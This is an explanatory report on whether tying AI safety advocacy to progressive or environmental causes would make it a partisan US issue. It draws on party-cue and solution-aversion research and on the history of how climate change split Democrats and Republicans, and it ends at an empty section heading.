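# Would tying AI safety to progressive or ecological causes make it a partisan issue?

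## What does tying AI safety to other causes mean, and how could it create a party label?

AI safety, in the political sense, is the cause of preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters mainly fear that companies will build systems people cannot control, and many think this could cause human extinction. Researchers also use the term for technical work on making AI systems reliable. Supporters of the political cause rely on that work, but their goal is to pass laws.

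AI safety advocates want governments to set rules on who may assemble and run the huge numbers of specialized chips that advanced AI needs (compute governance). They also want licenses for the most powerful systems, legal liability for the companies that build them, export controls on the chips, and treaties under which rival countries would hold back together. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists all of these requests and observes that people who make them are already in politics.

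Some advocates want to combine the campaign for these measures with older causes of the American left: protecting the climate and the natural world, narrowing economic inequality, defending workers, and racial and social justice. These causes overlap with concerns about AI. AI companies run large data centers that use a lot of electricity and water. If AI replaces workers, the owners of a few companies stand to collect what those workers used to earn. Employers, lenders and police forces use AI systems that may treat racial groups unequally. One commenter on the LessWrong essay counted the safety community's distance from the left among its worst missed opportunities, arguing that people who had absorbed the left's distrust of the profit motive would have been slower to take jobs at AI companies.

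The essay calls for a single-issue campaign, one that takes no position on anything beyond its own cause. It opens with an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and who posts about zoning reform between television appearances. Viewers would start to wonder whether the asteroid was real. The larger worry is that Republicans could come to regard AI safety as a Democratic cause, as many of them did with climate policy. One of the two parties that write American law may then stop listening to AI safety's supporters.

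### Four kinds of tie

Tying AI safety to another cause can mean four rather different things, and advocates control some of them much better than others.

The most explicit tie is a shared demand, in which one bill joins measures on different subjects so that legislators must accept or reject them together. Political scientists call this a policy bundle. The best-known American case is the Green New Deal resolution of 2019, which combined cuts in greenhouse gas emissions with a job guarantee and health care. An AI counterpart would be a bill that licensed the most powerful models and required data centers to run on renewable power.

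Advocates can also share an organization or a platform. A coalition may march together or publish a common list of positions without writing a bill. A commenter under the LessWrong essay named the Stop the Race campaign as a joint action by safety advocates and the left. Here the partisan signal comes from whom the advocates work with, and members may underrate it because each joined for their own cause.

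A party label can also come from a spokesperson whom the public already knows for something else. Senator Bernie Sanders, the country's most prominent democratic socialist, is also one of its most prominent politicians warning about existential risk from AI, and listeners' opinions of him on health care and billionaires affect how they hear those warnings. The same thing can happen on the right. The essay's defenders named Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Ron DeSantis as Republicans with serious worries about AI. A spokesperson can also make a cause's message less clear by turning to other subjects. After the climate activist Greta Thunberg did so, one commenter could no longer tell whether she still saw climate change as an emergency.

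Opponents can tie AI safety to other causes themselves by labeling it, as President Trump did when he likened AI warnings to climate warnings. A strict single-issue campaign would not prevent this, though it might make the label less convincing.

### The fear as a chain of four steps

Spelled out, the case against tying runs like this:

1. **A tie signals a party.** People who hear about AI safety together with a carbon tax conclude that it belongs to the Democrats. What opponents already say about AI safety, and how voters react to disputes over data centers, show which signals are in circulation.
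2. **Voters and politicians of the other party read the signal.** Many Americans could not name a single AI bill, so a signal may go out and reach almost nobody. Polls that report Republicans' and Democrats' answers separately, over time, are the evidence to look at.
3. **They move away.** Republicans who were worried, or had no opinion, become less worried or turn hostile. The history of climate change and experiments on joined climate policies bear most closely on this.
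4. **The cause loses votes it needs.** Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, and neither party has held 60 seats since 2010. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators present. The record of causes that one party has come to own shows how much this costs in practice, and what such a cause gains in exchange.

Tying AI safety to other causes hinders legislation only if every step in the chain happens. If Republican voters become less supportive of AI safety but their senators still support the bill, perhaps for reasons related to China, the tie hasn't affected the law. If Democratic support grows faster than Republican support falls, a state with a Democratic legislature may pass more AI safety legislation than it would have otherwise.

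### Sorting, polarization and the partisan gap

People who argue about this often use "polarized" to mean several different things. The basic measure is the partisan gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view. Suppose 60% of each party's voters worry about losing control of AI, so the gap is zero. Then some Republicans stop worrying and some Democrats start, until 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are worried. If the parties are equally large, the overall level of worry hasn't changed, but the gap is now 40 points. This change is called partisan sorting, in which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party.

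Polarization is a widening partisan gap, whatever produced it. Suppose that, from the same starting point, alarm spreads everywhere but faster on the left, until 90% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans are worried. The gap has grown by 20 points, which counts as polarization, yet the cause has more Republican sympathizers than it had at the start. The fear about tying AI safety to other causes concerns the first scenario. Because a poll could show a widening gap in either scenario, one has to look at the Republican number separately to tell which has occurred.

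*How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization*, a modeling study that uses German opinion data on climate change, distinguishes the spread of party divisions to more and more issues from the drifting apart of opinions themselves. Party divisions can spread to many issues in a country while opinions drift apart only a little, so the parties could come to differ on AI without voters becoming more extreme about it.

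AI could also become a partisan issue among politicians but not among voters. On gun control, for example, most Republican voters have for years told pollsters that they favor background checks for all buyers, but most Republican senators have voted against requiring them.

### How unrelated positions come to travel together

Tying AI safety to causes such as forests or wages could give it a party label partly because people guess others' politics from the topics they discuss. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, about 800 people judged the politics of a scientist, Dr. Wilson, in an experiment that varied the topic of Wilson's article. On a five-point scale, people in the marijuana condition placed Wilson almost half a point further toward the conservative end than people in the flu condition did. Climate change shifted the guess about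 a quarter of a point toward the liberal end. These shifts are modest, and guesses about one scientist may not carry over to views of a whole movement.

These guesses hold up because positions on different issues do cluster by party, and activists cause much of that clustering. The political scientists Geoffrey Layman and Thomas Carsey use the term "conflict extension" for a pattern they observed in American politics from the 1970s on. Democrats and Republicans moved apart on economic welfare, race and cultural questions such as abortion during the same decades, although an older view had expected new party conflicts to replace old ones. In 2010 Layman, Carsey and three colleagues traced the process among delegates to the parties' national conventions. They argue that open nominating contests attract activists with strong views on several issues, and that ambitious politicians take clear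 positions on all of those issues to win them over. Activists who stay with the party then bring their other opinions into line with it, and repeated surveys of the same delegates showed many of them doing so.

If the theory holds for AI, a coalition staffed by people who hold the whole Democratic set of positions would make AI safety part of that set without anyone deciding to. The evidence comes from surveys over several decades, which cannot isolate causes as an experiment can. Layman and colleagues found clear signs of conflict extension among activists, but only tentative signs that activists led everyone else.

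Recruitment adds to the effect. Page and Ruebeck (2025), in *Reaching Across the Aisle*, ran online experiments with 20,000 participants on how people spread a climate lobbying campaign. Democrats randomly paired with other Americans were 27% more likely to invite a fellow Democrat than a Republican to email Congress. A movement that begins on the left will tend to grow there even if its leaders want Republicans to join.

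### When the party label outweighs the policy

If the signal does reach people, its effect depends on how strongly they respond to party cues, which are signals about where a party stands that people use to decide what they think. The classic study of how strongly people respond is Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), and its answer is surprising.

Cohen, a psychologist then at Yale, gave 79 students an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan that paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and provided full medical insurance, $2,000 in food stamps and two years of college tuition. Others read about a harsh plan that paid $250 a month, had a lifetime limit of a year and a half, and offered almost nothing else. No real program was more generous than the first or stricter than the second. Cohen also varied which party backed the plan. In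 some reports, 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and in others the figures were reversed.

The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor). Liberals gave it an average of 5.46 if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if they opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without it. Once the students knew where the parties stood, liberals did not prefer the generous plan to the harsh one, and conservatives did not prefer the harsh one.

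The students could tell the plans apart. In a second study, 54 liberal students saw either a plan with no party information or one backed by the party that would usually oppose it. Without the information, they preferred the generous plan, 4.75 to 3.31. With it, they rated a harsh plan that Democrats supported at 5.00 and a generous plan that Republicans supported at 3.20. In Cohen's last study, 76% of the liberal students who read only a description of a job training program wrote an editorial in favor of it. Among those who also learned that Democrats opposed the program, 71% wrote against it. This second group also imagined the program as involving more menial work and lower pay than the first group did. In all of the studies, participants ranked their party's view at or near the bottom of the things that had influenced them.

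Cohen expected party cues to work best when a policy is ambiguous and people see their party as relevant to it. Abortion would not be ambiguous in this sense, since almost everyone already has an idea of what it involves. A licensing regime for AI models is much more ambiguous because few voters have any picture of what it would do. They could be led to imagine a modest safety inspection or a government takeover of the software industry.

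Cohen's results are limited because he tested few students and picked them for strong partisanship and strong feelings about welfare. The vote counts he invented were more lopsided than most real ones, and the first study included quotable lines from party politicians for and against the policy. Later research has found less dramatic effects. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026), by Tappin and McKay, notes that the influence of party cues varies enormously between contexts. In its two large experiments, information about the policy weakened the cue's influence, while getting people to think harder did not. Rasmus Skytte measured cues as they occur in actual news coverage, where they tend to be subtler and to come with more detail about the policy. According to PoliSciData's summary of that work, *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, most people barely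 changed their views.

So tying AI safety to other causes would probably do the most harm where people hear the label and little else, which is more likely in a social media post or campaign advertisement than in a long news report on a bill.

Cohen also found, without having predicted it, that both liberal and conservative students rated a plan higher when it went against its sponsors' reputation. When Republicans backed the plans, the generous one scored 4.94 and the harsh one 3.70. When Democrats backed them, the harsh plan had a smaller advantage that could have been chance. If this carries over, a bill to regulate AI companies would gain more from a Republican sponsor than from another Democratic one. The effect also doesn't support the idea that only Republicans follow labels. *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* reports roughly equal responses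 on the two sides, so an AI safety movement with a conservative label should expect trouble among Democrats.

People may react against the other party as well as follow their own. *How Affective Polarization Shapes Americans' Political Beliefs* examined the role of affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party as distinct from disagreement with it, in responses to the COVID-19 pandemic. This dislike politicized beliefs that had seemed neutral but had little effect on beliefs that were already political. A cause without a firm party label is therefore more vulnerable to this effect than one that already has a label.

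### Who moves first

A party can't give a cue until it has a position, and on a new issue someone has to take a position first. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) tested how much depends on who that is.

The researchers recruited 4,581 Democrats and Republicans for two online experiments, each with ten separate "worlds." Participants agreed or disagreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar matters, chosen because few people had settled opinions about them. In eight of the worlds, each participant could see which party had been more likely to agree so far, with the statement printed in that party's color, and each answer updated what the next participant saw. In the other two worlds, people answered without this information. The first kind of world can produce an opinion cascade, in which later people copy earlier ones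 and a small initial lean grows.

In the first experiment, the average partisan gap was 8 to 10 points in the worlds without party information and 21 to 29 points in the worlds with it, depending on how strongly people identified with their party. Which party agreed more with a statement was close to random. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party that agreed more in one world agreed less in another. A statement about genetic information became a Democratic position in two worlds and a Republican one in two others. The views of the first ten people to answer predicted those of everyone after them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The views people gave without party information were a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.18.

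This evidence suggests that the content of AI safety doesn't determine which party will adopt it. The LessWrong essay makes a similar point about AI safety's demands, since regulating technology companies sounds left-wing and beating China sounds right-wing. A few early, visible supporters could therefore influence which party adopts AI safety more than the arguments do.

The second experiment tempers that conclusion. Macy and colleagues turned the survey into a game, offering $100 for correctly predicting which party would agree, and first asked participants to pick an explanation for their party's position. Once people had to think about how a statement related to their party, the first ten movers' answers predicted the outcome less well (0.42), and opinion in the worlds without party information predicted it better (0.69). Both experiments also left out news coverage, campaigning and conversation,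 and explicitly addressed people as Democrats or Republicans. AI is also a familiar subject in late 2026, and many of its first movers, including people from both parties, have already taken positions.

*How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models the same process mathematically and suggests that the outcome depends on where opinion starts. In the model, members of two groups like to match their own side and differ from the other. If both groups start evenly divided between two options, the balance is unstable, and a few people changing sides can send the groups entirely to opposite options. If both groups instead start with the same majority for one option, the larger group can never go over to the unpopular one, though the smaller group still could. The model unrealistically assumes that everyone influences everyone else, but it gives some reason to think that a worry shared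 by clear majorities of both parties is less likely to become partisan than one that divides each party down the middle.

### Doubting the danger because of the cure

Party cues and cascades both work through allegiance. But even when nobody mentions a party, people can doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solutions. Campbell and Kay (2014) described this mechanism in *Solution Aversion*.

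Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or another regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to what Democrats believed about the temperature rise. But liberals who supported gun control behaved as the Republicans had, playing down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

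This would make tying AI safety to another cause more damaging than a dispute over policy. A Republican who dislikes carbon taxes might conclude from a joint campaign that AI is not dangerous, and would then have no reason to support any AI safety measure, including those unrelated to carbon. The sizes of the effects are uncertain because Campbell and Kay's experiments had between 120 and 188 participants, so each of the Republican percentages comes from a few dozen people at most. The researchers called for larger samples.

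Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, studied a situation closer to that of AI safety because they started with issues on which the parties did not differ. In four experiments, they attached a liberal or conservative solution to such an issue, and a partisan gap opened in how serious people thought the problem was. People who disliked the solution played the problem down, while people who liked it played the problem up, which Kafka and colleagues call solution attraction. The belief that one party's gain must be the other's loss contributed to this gap. Tying AI safety to progressive causes might therefore raise concern about AI among Democrats and lower it among Republicans.

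Solution aversion is also a problem for those who want to keep AI safety a single-issue cause. Government regulation of industry put Republicans off in the climate experiment, and it is most of what AI safety advocates ask for. Even an organization that worked only on AI safety would propose licenses and liability, so solution aversion predicts some Republican resistance to it. Tying AI safety to other causes would add any further resistance that a carbon tax or a wealth tax provokes. The choice of remedy could matter as much as the choice of allies. Controls on exporting chips to China, for example, may provoke less aversion among Republicans than a new federal licensing agency would.

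Nearly all of the experiments concern ordinary citizens, but the chain also requires politicians to move. Influence runs at least partly from politicians to citizens. Macy and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, in whose model of public opinion politicians, pundits and party leaders move early on unfamiliar issues. Zaller's example is Richard Nixon, who imposed wage and price controls in 1971. Republicans were supposed to abhor that policy, but rank-and-file Republicans promptly switched to the president's position.

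## How did climate change become a party issue in the United States?

Richard Nixon, the Republican president whose supporters came to back price controls after he did, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. For the next twenty years, politicians of either party could champion environmental protection.

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising less regulation, and his administration cut a new center for climate research. But in 1988 he called the Montreal Protocol, the treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, "a monumental achievement," and the Senate approved it unanimously. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, by AI Impacts, also credits his administration with a leading part in designing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarizes climate research. George H. W. Bush supported the UN's framework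 convention on climate change in 1992, and the Senate approved it without recording individual votes.

Before the 1990s, Republican voters cared about the environment too. The General Social Survey, an academic poll, has asked Americans since the 1970s whether the government spends too little on it. AI Impacts reports in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* that Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to say yes in the mid-to-late 1970s, but that rising Republican support closed the gap by the end of the 1980s. The Society Pages, summarizing the study by McCright, Xiao and Dunlap that supplied these figures, describes the gap as steady from 1974 to 1990. In both accounts, the gap began to grow after 1990, when Republican support fell and Democratic support stayed about the same.

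### From an energy tax to Kyoto

Al Gore, a Democrat, led hearings in the House of Representatives against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the drought and heat waves of 1988, environmental groups took up global warming as a main cause, partly because it gave people who worked on forests, air pollution and energy a common reason to cut emissions. People who suspected that the science was an excuse for the policy could quote Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator, who argued that conserving energy would be good policy "even if the theory of global warming is wrong."

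Bill Clinton chose Gore as his running mate in 1992 and won endorsements from environmental organizations that had mostly kept out of party politics. The following year his administration proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit little carbon. The administration granted exemptions to some industries that asked for them, and more industries then asked. Congress passed a much weaker gasoline tax instead. In 1994 Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. The energy tax was one of several issues in that campaign, along with a ban on assault weapons.

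Climate treaties became contentious too. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously that it would not support a treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but exempted developing countries. Later that year, Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue negotiations over a treaty with that exemption. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

The White House campaigned for the treaty that fall. To measure the effect on public opinion, the political psychologists Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook surveyed 688 adults by telephone in September and early October, before the campaign, and surveyed the public again after it (*American Opinion on Global Warming*, 1998). In both surveys, most Americans believed that warming was real and harmful and that something should be done. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved toward the administration's position and strong Republicans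 moved away from it. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that opinion had become more politicized.

George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol after taking office in 2001. Gore returned to the subject in 2006 with the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which won an Academy Award, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize the next year. Some prominent Republicans were still proposing climate policies. In California, Arnold Schwarzenegger introduced a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, and John McCain sponsored a similar national bill. Barack Obama's election in 2008 made federal climate legislation look likely, and Republican opposition hardened within months.

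### What the polls recorded

Gallup has asked the same question since 1997, so its polls show which party's views changed and when. The table gives the share of each party who said the effects of global warming had already begun. The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the latest come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026).

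| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question grew by 30 points between 1997 and 2008, with 24 points coming from Democrats becoming more convinced and only six from Republicans becoming less so. Those years make up most of the period that people remember as the time when the right turned against climate science. The share of Republicans who were convinced then fell from 42% to 29% in two years. Democrats also became less convinced in those two years, during a severe recession, but by half as much.

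Democrats' and Republicans' views on what causes warming shifted by more similar amounts. In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human activity was the main cause. In 2026, 90% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so. Only 6% of Republicans now worry "a great deal" about climate change, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reports lower figures for both parties, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans blaming human activity, in a survey that also counted people who were unsure or saw no solid evidence of warming. The gap has been at least 46 points in every such survey since 2016. It is as wide on policy, where 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans told Pew that they supported more federal action, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame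 Climate Change* (2026). Republicans differ by age, however. Pew found that about four in ten of those under 30 blame human activity, compared with 8% of those 65 and older.

These polls interview different people each time, so some of the Republican decline may reflect partisan sorting. Voters who worried about the climate may have left the party, or skeptics may have joined it, without anybody changing their mind.

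### Did environmentalists choose the wrong allies?

Jeffrey Heninger wrote the 2024 AI Impacts report *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* to find lessons for AI safety. He argues that the split was not inevitable. The environment is unusually divisive even for American politics. AI Impacts notes that, of 24 issues Gallup asked about in 2023, whether to prioritize the environment over energy development tied with government health care for the widest partisan gap. Republicans believed in small government throughout the 1980s and still supported environmental protection, so that belief alone cannot explain why they stopped. Heninger concludes that particular people's decisions must account for much of the change.

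In this account, the choice of allies mattered most. Climate scientists and environmentalists worked with Democrats, above all Gore, and did not seriously look for a rising Republican ally. As late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly published doubts about climate science. Heninger thinks environmentalists could have persuaded some of the others to listen, but fossil fuel companies built ties with them instead. The energy tax and Kyoto also gave Republican politicians two unpopular proposals to campaign against. The summary *Environmentalism's Partisanship* describes the movement's failure to approach Republicans as neglect.

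Heninger also blames mission creep, the gradual addition of goals to an organization's original one. The Sierra Club, for example, now supports abortion rights, and major environmental groups have embraced social justice. This part of the argument is the most relevant to tying AI safety to other causes, but it is also the part Heninger is least certain about. Heninger acknowledges in the report that the link between environmentalism and social justice may have been weak when the partisan gap began to open, and in a later discussion guessed that many of these positions dated from the 1990s or 2000s.

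A critic who reviewed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference would have recommended rejecting it. The reviewer accepted that environmental politics had split along party lines and found it somewhat plausible that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame. But Clinton and Gore were politicians, and the reviewer found little evidence in the report about the environmental movement's own choices. The reviewer also found little support for the claim that congressional Republicans and conservative think tanks were open to an alliance in the early 1990s, and none for the claim that environmentalists had worked only with Democrats. Heninger had settled on an explanation by ruling out others, which is risky when historical trends have many causes. The reviewer also asked why Gore's fight with Reagan over research money had not split the parties at the time.

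The reviewer proposed a rival explanation, that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and each side was strong enough to win the backing of a major party. On this view, the conflict broke out in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits, and environmentalists would have lost most Republicans however friendly they had been to them. The reviewer added that without Gore, neither party might have pursued serious climate action, and that Gore came extremely close to becoming president in 2000.

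A former environmental lobbyist's response to Heninger's history also counts against the claim of neglect. The lobbyist recalled working closely with the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and other conservative groups from about 1990, and winning some battles alongside them. By 2001, the lobbyist said, these coalitions were eroding because working together had become risky for the partners' fundraising, reputations and access to politicians. This is one person's memory of environmental issues in general, but it describes a bipartisan effort that failed under outside pressure.

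Heninger has answered objections of this kind in discussions of the report, and agrees that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks deserve more blame than environmentalists. The report concentrates on environmentalists because it was meant to find out what an activist movement can do, and no movement can decide whether companies will lobby against it. That is a sensible reason to study the movement's choices, but it does not answer the reviewer's main complaint, which was the lack of evidence that different choices would have produced a different result.

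Another critic objected that Heninger's evidence was mostly about climate change and said little about wildlife or public land. Heninger replied that other environmental issues had also become partisan, and cited a poll of the Mountain West in which the partisan gap on energy and the environment was 27 points, about half the national figure. The report's case that the split was unusually large is therefore fairly strong, but its claim that better alliances would have prevented the split is largely conjecture.

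### The industry's campaign

Sociologists have generally put more weight on organized opposition. The literature review *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism* traces climate denial to conservative organizations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century. The campaign grew after 1989, when fossil fuel and manufacturing companies founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks accepted industry money, hired skeptical experts and circulated reports arguing that the science was uncertain and that action would damage the economy.

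McCright and Dunlap counted the think tanks' publications and the witnesses at congressional hearings. The think tanks produced fewer than ten publications a year in the early 1990s, mostly from the Marshall Institute, and many more starting in 1996 and 1997, around the Kyoto debate. After Republicans took Congress in 1994, its committees held fewer hearings on climate change and invited about as many skeptics as mainstream scientists. These counts fit the timing of the change among politicians well, but they don't show whether the think tanks persuaded Republican members of Congress or supplied arguments they already wanted.

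The timing fits voters less well, because the Global Climate Coalition had disbanded before most of the gap in Gallup's polls appeared. But Dunlap and colleagues describe a second surge of opposition in 2009, when the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, joined the fight against Obama's climate bill. Americans for Prosperity, which the oil billionaires Charles and David Koch helped fund, directed much of the movement's anger at climate legislation. The share of Republicans who believed warming had begun fell by 10 points between the polls of March 2008 and March 2009, and the protests took off only that spring and summer. So the Tea Party cannot have started the decline, though it may have deepened it and kept belief low afterward.

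Dunlap and colleagues think the campaign worked by making denial the normal position among Republican politicians and activists. These leaders may then have influenced ordinary Republicans, so the campaign could have mattered even if few voters read think tank reports.

### Gore as a party cue

Political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied the messages about climate change that voters received through the news. Their essay for the Breakthrough Institute, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, reports that people and groups who denied climate change appeared in no more than a quarter of climate news articles between 1984 and 2014. Organizations devoted to denial appeared less often over time. Industry groups appeared more often, but they denied the science in only 16% of their messages. References to politicians doubled, from about a quarter of coverage at the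 time of the Kyoto Protocol to over half in 2014.

Most of the politicians who appeared in climate news coverage were Democrats. At times Democratic leaders appeared in more than half of climate stories, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans appeared less and less. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of their messages cast doubt on the science, but in Obama's second term over 40% were hostile to climate science or policy. Merkley and Stecula infer that many Republican voters became skeptics by reacting against Democrats before their own leaders had given them a consistent signal.

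Gore is the best example of a strong party cue for Republicans. In 2007 he featured in almost a quarter of the climate reports on network television news and more than half of those on Fox News. About three-quarters of Republicans had an unfavorable opinion of him when his film came out.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate skepticism and compared them with news content, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. According to the Breakthrough essay, the Democratic cues tended to come first. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more skeptical of it.

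Other studies support the idea that the split spread through political news. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seemed to sort by party only as they learned about the issue and what political leaders thought of it. Dunlap and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern in surveys from 2010 to 2016. Among Republicans, 40% of those who did not claim to understand global warming very well said that its effects had begun, compared with 25% of those who did claim to. Democrats who claimed to understand the subject were more likely than other Democrats to believe this. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no effect on their doubts about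 evolution, which politicians seldom discuss. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, the results for the two subjects should have been more similar.

The evidence that political leaders mattered is stronger than the evidence that Democrats in particular drove Republicans away. Democratic politicians talk about climate change most when they are trying to pass a law, so Republicans who hear more from them in a given quarter might also reasonably fear higher fuel prices. Sorensen's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* describes research by the sociologist Erik Johnson that has the same problem. Johnson studied the opinions of more than 20,000 people over four decades and found that support for environmental spending fell under Democratic presidents, who seem to mobilize Republican opposition. Republicans could be reacting to a president they dislike or to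 the real prospect of regulation.

Gallup's main series also shows no clear effect from the film. Among Republicans, belief that warming had begun stood at 45% two months before the film's release and 46% the following March. The share who thought the news exaggerated the problem rose from 52% in 2006 to 59% in 2008, then by another 13 points over the next two years. The larger rise coincided with Obama's election and the fight over his legislation.

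George Marshall, founder of Climate Outreach, also objected in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that counting messages treats them as equally persuasive, when a confident storyteller who denies the science can have more effect in one appearance than a cautious scientist has in several. Marshall agreed that the usual story about denial needed challenging, but thought that oil companies and libertarian think tanks had created the conditions for it.

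### Remedies that already suited Democrats

Republicans may also have doubted the problem because they disliked the proposed solutions, as in Campbell and Kay's experiment. The history offers some support for this, since Republicans in Congress turned against climate policy around the time of the energy tax and Kyoto, which were among the first serious attempts to make Americans pay for cutting emissions.

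But Reagan backed the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty that imposed regulation. Cost may explain why climate change was treated differently, since chemical companies could replace the substances that harmed the ozone layer far more easily than the economy could replace coal and oil. If so, a general dislike of government mattered less than how much the regulation cost and who had to pay, which is close to the critical reviewer's explanation.

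Cap-and-trade is a better test because it was designed to suit conservatives by relying on a market, and Republicans had once favored it. George H. W. Bush signed a law in 1990 that used it against acid rain. When Democrats, who held the presidency and Congress, put it at the center of their climate bill in 2009, nearly all House Republicans voted no. Republicans had apparently come to care more about party leaders' positions than about the type of policy, as Cohen's students did.

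Different causes probably mattered most at different stages. Costly proposals and industry pressure most plausibly explain why Republican politicians turned against climate policy in the 1990s. Signals from leaders of both parties best explain how the division spread to voters who followed the news. Environmentalists' choice of allies may have made both changes easier, but this explanation has the least direct evidence.

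### Why other countries divided less

Left and right disagree about climate change in many democracies, but seldom as much as in the United States, which suggests that the issue does not inevitably set left against right. AI Impacts cites a 2021 Pew survey that asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. In seven of them, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, left and right did not differ significantly. The American gap was almost twice as large as the next largest.

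General hostility between parties doesn't explain the partisan gap on climate change. Heninger found no correlation between the two across the 14 countries where they could be compared. South Koreans and the French report strong partisan conflict in their societies, yet the survey found no significant climate gap in either country. In France, Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen both wanted to rely mainly on nuclear power for electricity, so a voter who disliked one of them gained little by rejecting climate policy.

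Pew asked about willingness to change one's own life, which is not the same as support for a tax or a treaty, and it compared ideological groups, which match party supporters only roughly. The United States also has a large oil and gas industry and only two major parties, so an industry that wins over one party has the support of half the political system. Japan and France have no comparable industry to defend. The international evidence therefore shows that some countries can avoid a wide split, but not whether the United States could have.

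Britain is the most useful comparison because its right wing also turned toward free markets in the 1980s. For about three decades, British Conservatives heard from leaders of their own party that climate change was real. Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, called for international action on climate change at the United Nations in 1989. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which set binding limits on emissions, and only a handful of members voted against it. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government committed the country to net zero emissions by 2050.

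That agreement has since weakened. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, another Conservative prime minister, delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars by five years. In October 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. By then the Conservatives were losing voters to Reform UK, a party further to the right that campaigned against net zero, and British policy was starting to affect which cars and boilers people could buy. Early support from the right seems to have delayed the split in Britain by a generation, but it did not prevent it once households were closer to bearing the costs and a rival party could win votes by attacking climate policy.

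### What the climate case suggests about AI

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether global warming had begun grew from four percentage points in 1997 to 34 in 2008. A small partisan gap in an early poll is therefore little assurance that AI safety will stay nonpartisan. But members of each party were split almost evenly on the warming question in 1997, and the mathematical model of out-group animosity suggests that broad agreement would have been more stable.

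The evidence that tying climate change to other progressive causes made it partisan is more mixed than the usual warning implies. The Green New Deal came too late to cause the party split, which was already wide in 2008. Environmental groups may have taken up other progressive causes earlier, but nobody has shown that this came before the split or contributed much to it. The best-supported tie is a shared spokesperson. Most of Al Gore's climate message involved no other cause, but Republicans already knew him as a Democrat they had voted against. Even a single-issue campaign could become associated with a party if someone like him led it.

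This evidence comes from one issue in one country, during decades when American voters were also sorting themselves by party on many other subjects. Some gap on climate change would probably have opened whatever environmentalists did. Nobody can test what would have happened if the best-known advocate of climate action in the 1990s had been a Republican, and the critical reviewer doubted that the movement could have found one. Advocates can only work with politicians who are willing to speak. AI safety has an advantage because several well-known Republicans have already warned about AI while the parties' positions are still forming.

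## Does joining climate policy to other progressive causes win or lose support?

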